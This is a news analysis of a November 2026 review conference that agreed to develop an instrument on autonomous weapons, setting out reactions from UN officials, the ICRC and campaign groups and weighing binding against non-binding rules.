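The convention's seventh review conference met for five days in November 2026. Its members agreed to spend two years producing an instrument on autonomous weapons, as Anews reported, but did not agree on whether it will be legally binding. The expert group will recommend whether it should be, and a binding protocol remains an option.

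Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most countries wanted binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference settled on "develop". The verb matters because governments negotiate treaties, whereas experts can develop a list of good practices. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

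António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch also criticised it.

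Nakamitsu's judgement is defensible, since the talks had gone on for more than ten years without any commitment to produce an instrument. But the critics are right about the delay, because a company that retrains its recognition software every month will release 24 more versions in those two years. Even then, a binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it. A treaty without Russia and the United States could still influence what other armies buy and what companies are willing to sell them, but it would leave out two of the countries with the most advanced programmes.

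A non-binding instrument might attract both. One precedent is the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Armies may more readily accept rules on testing methods, or on the records they keep for each attack, if no court will enforce them. But the lack of enforcement also makes such rules easy to abandon in a war, when jamming gives commanders the strongest reason to let the drone decide.
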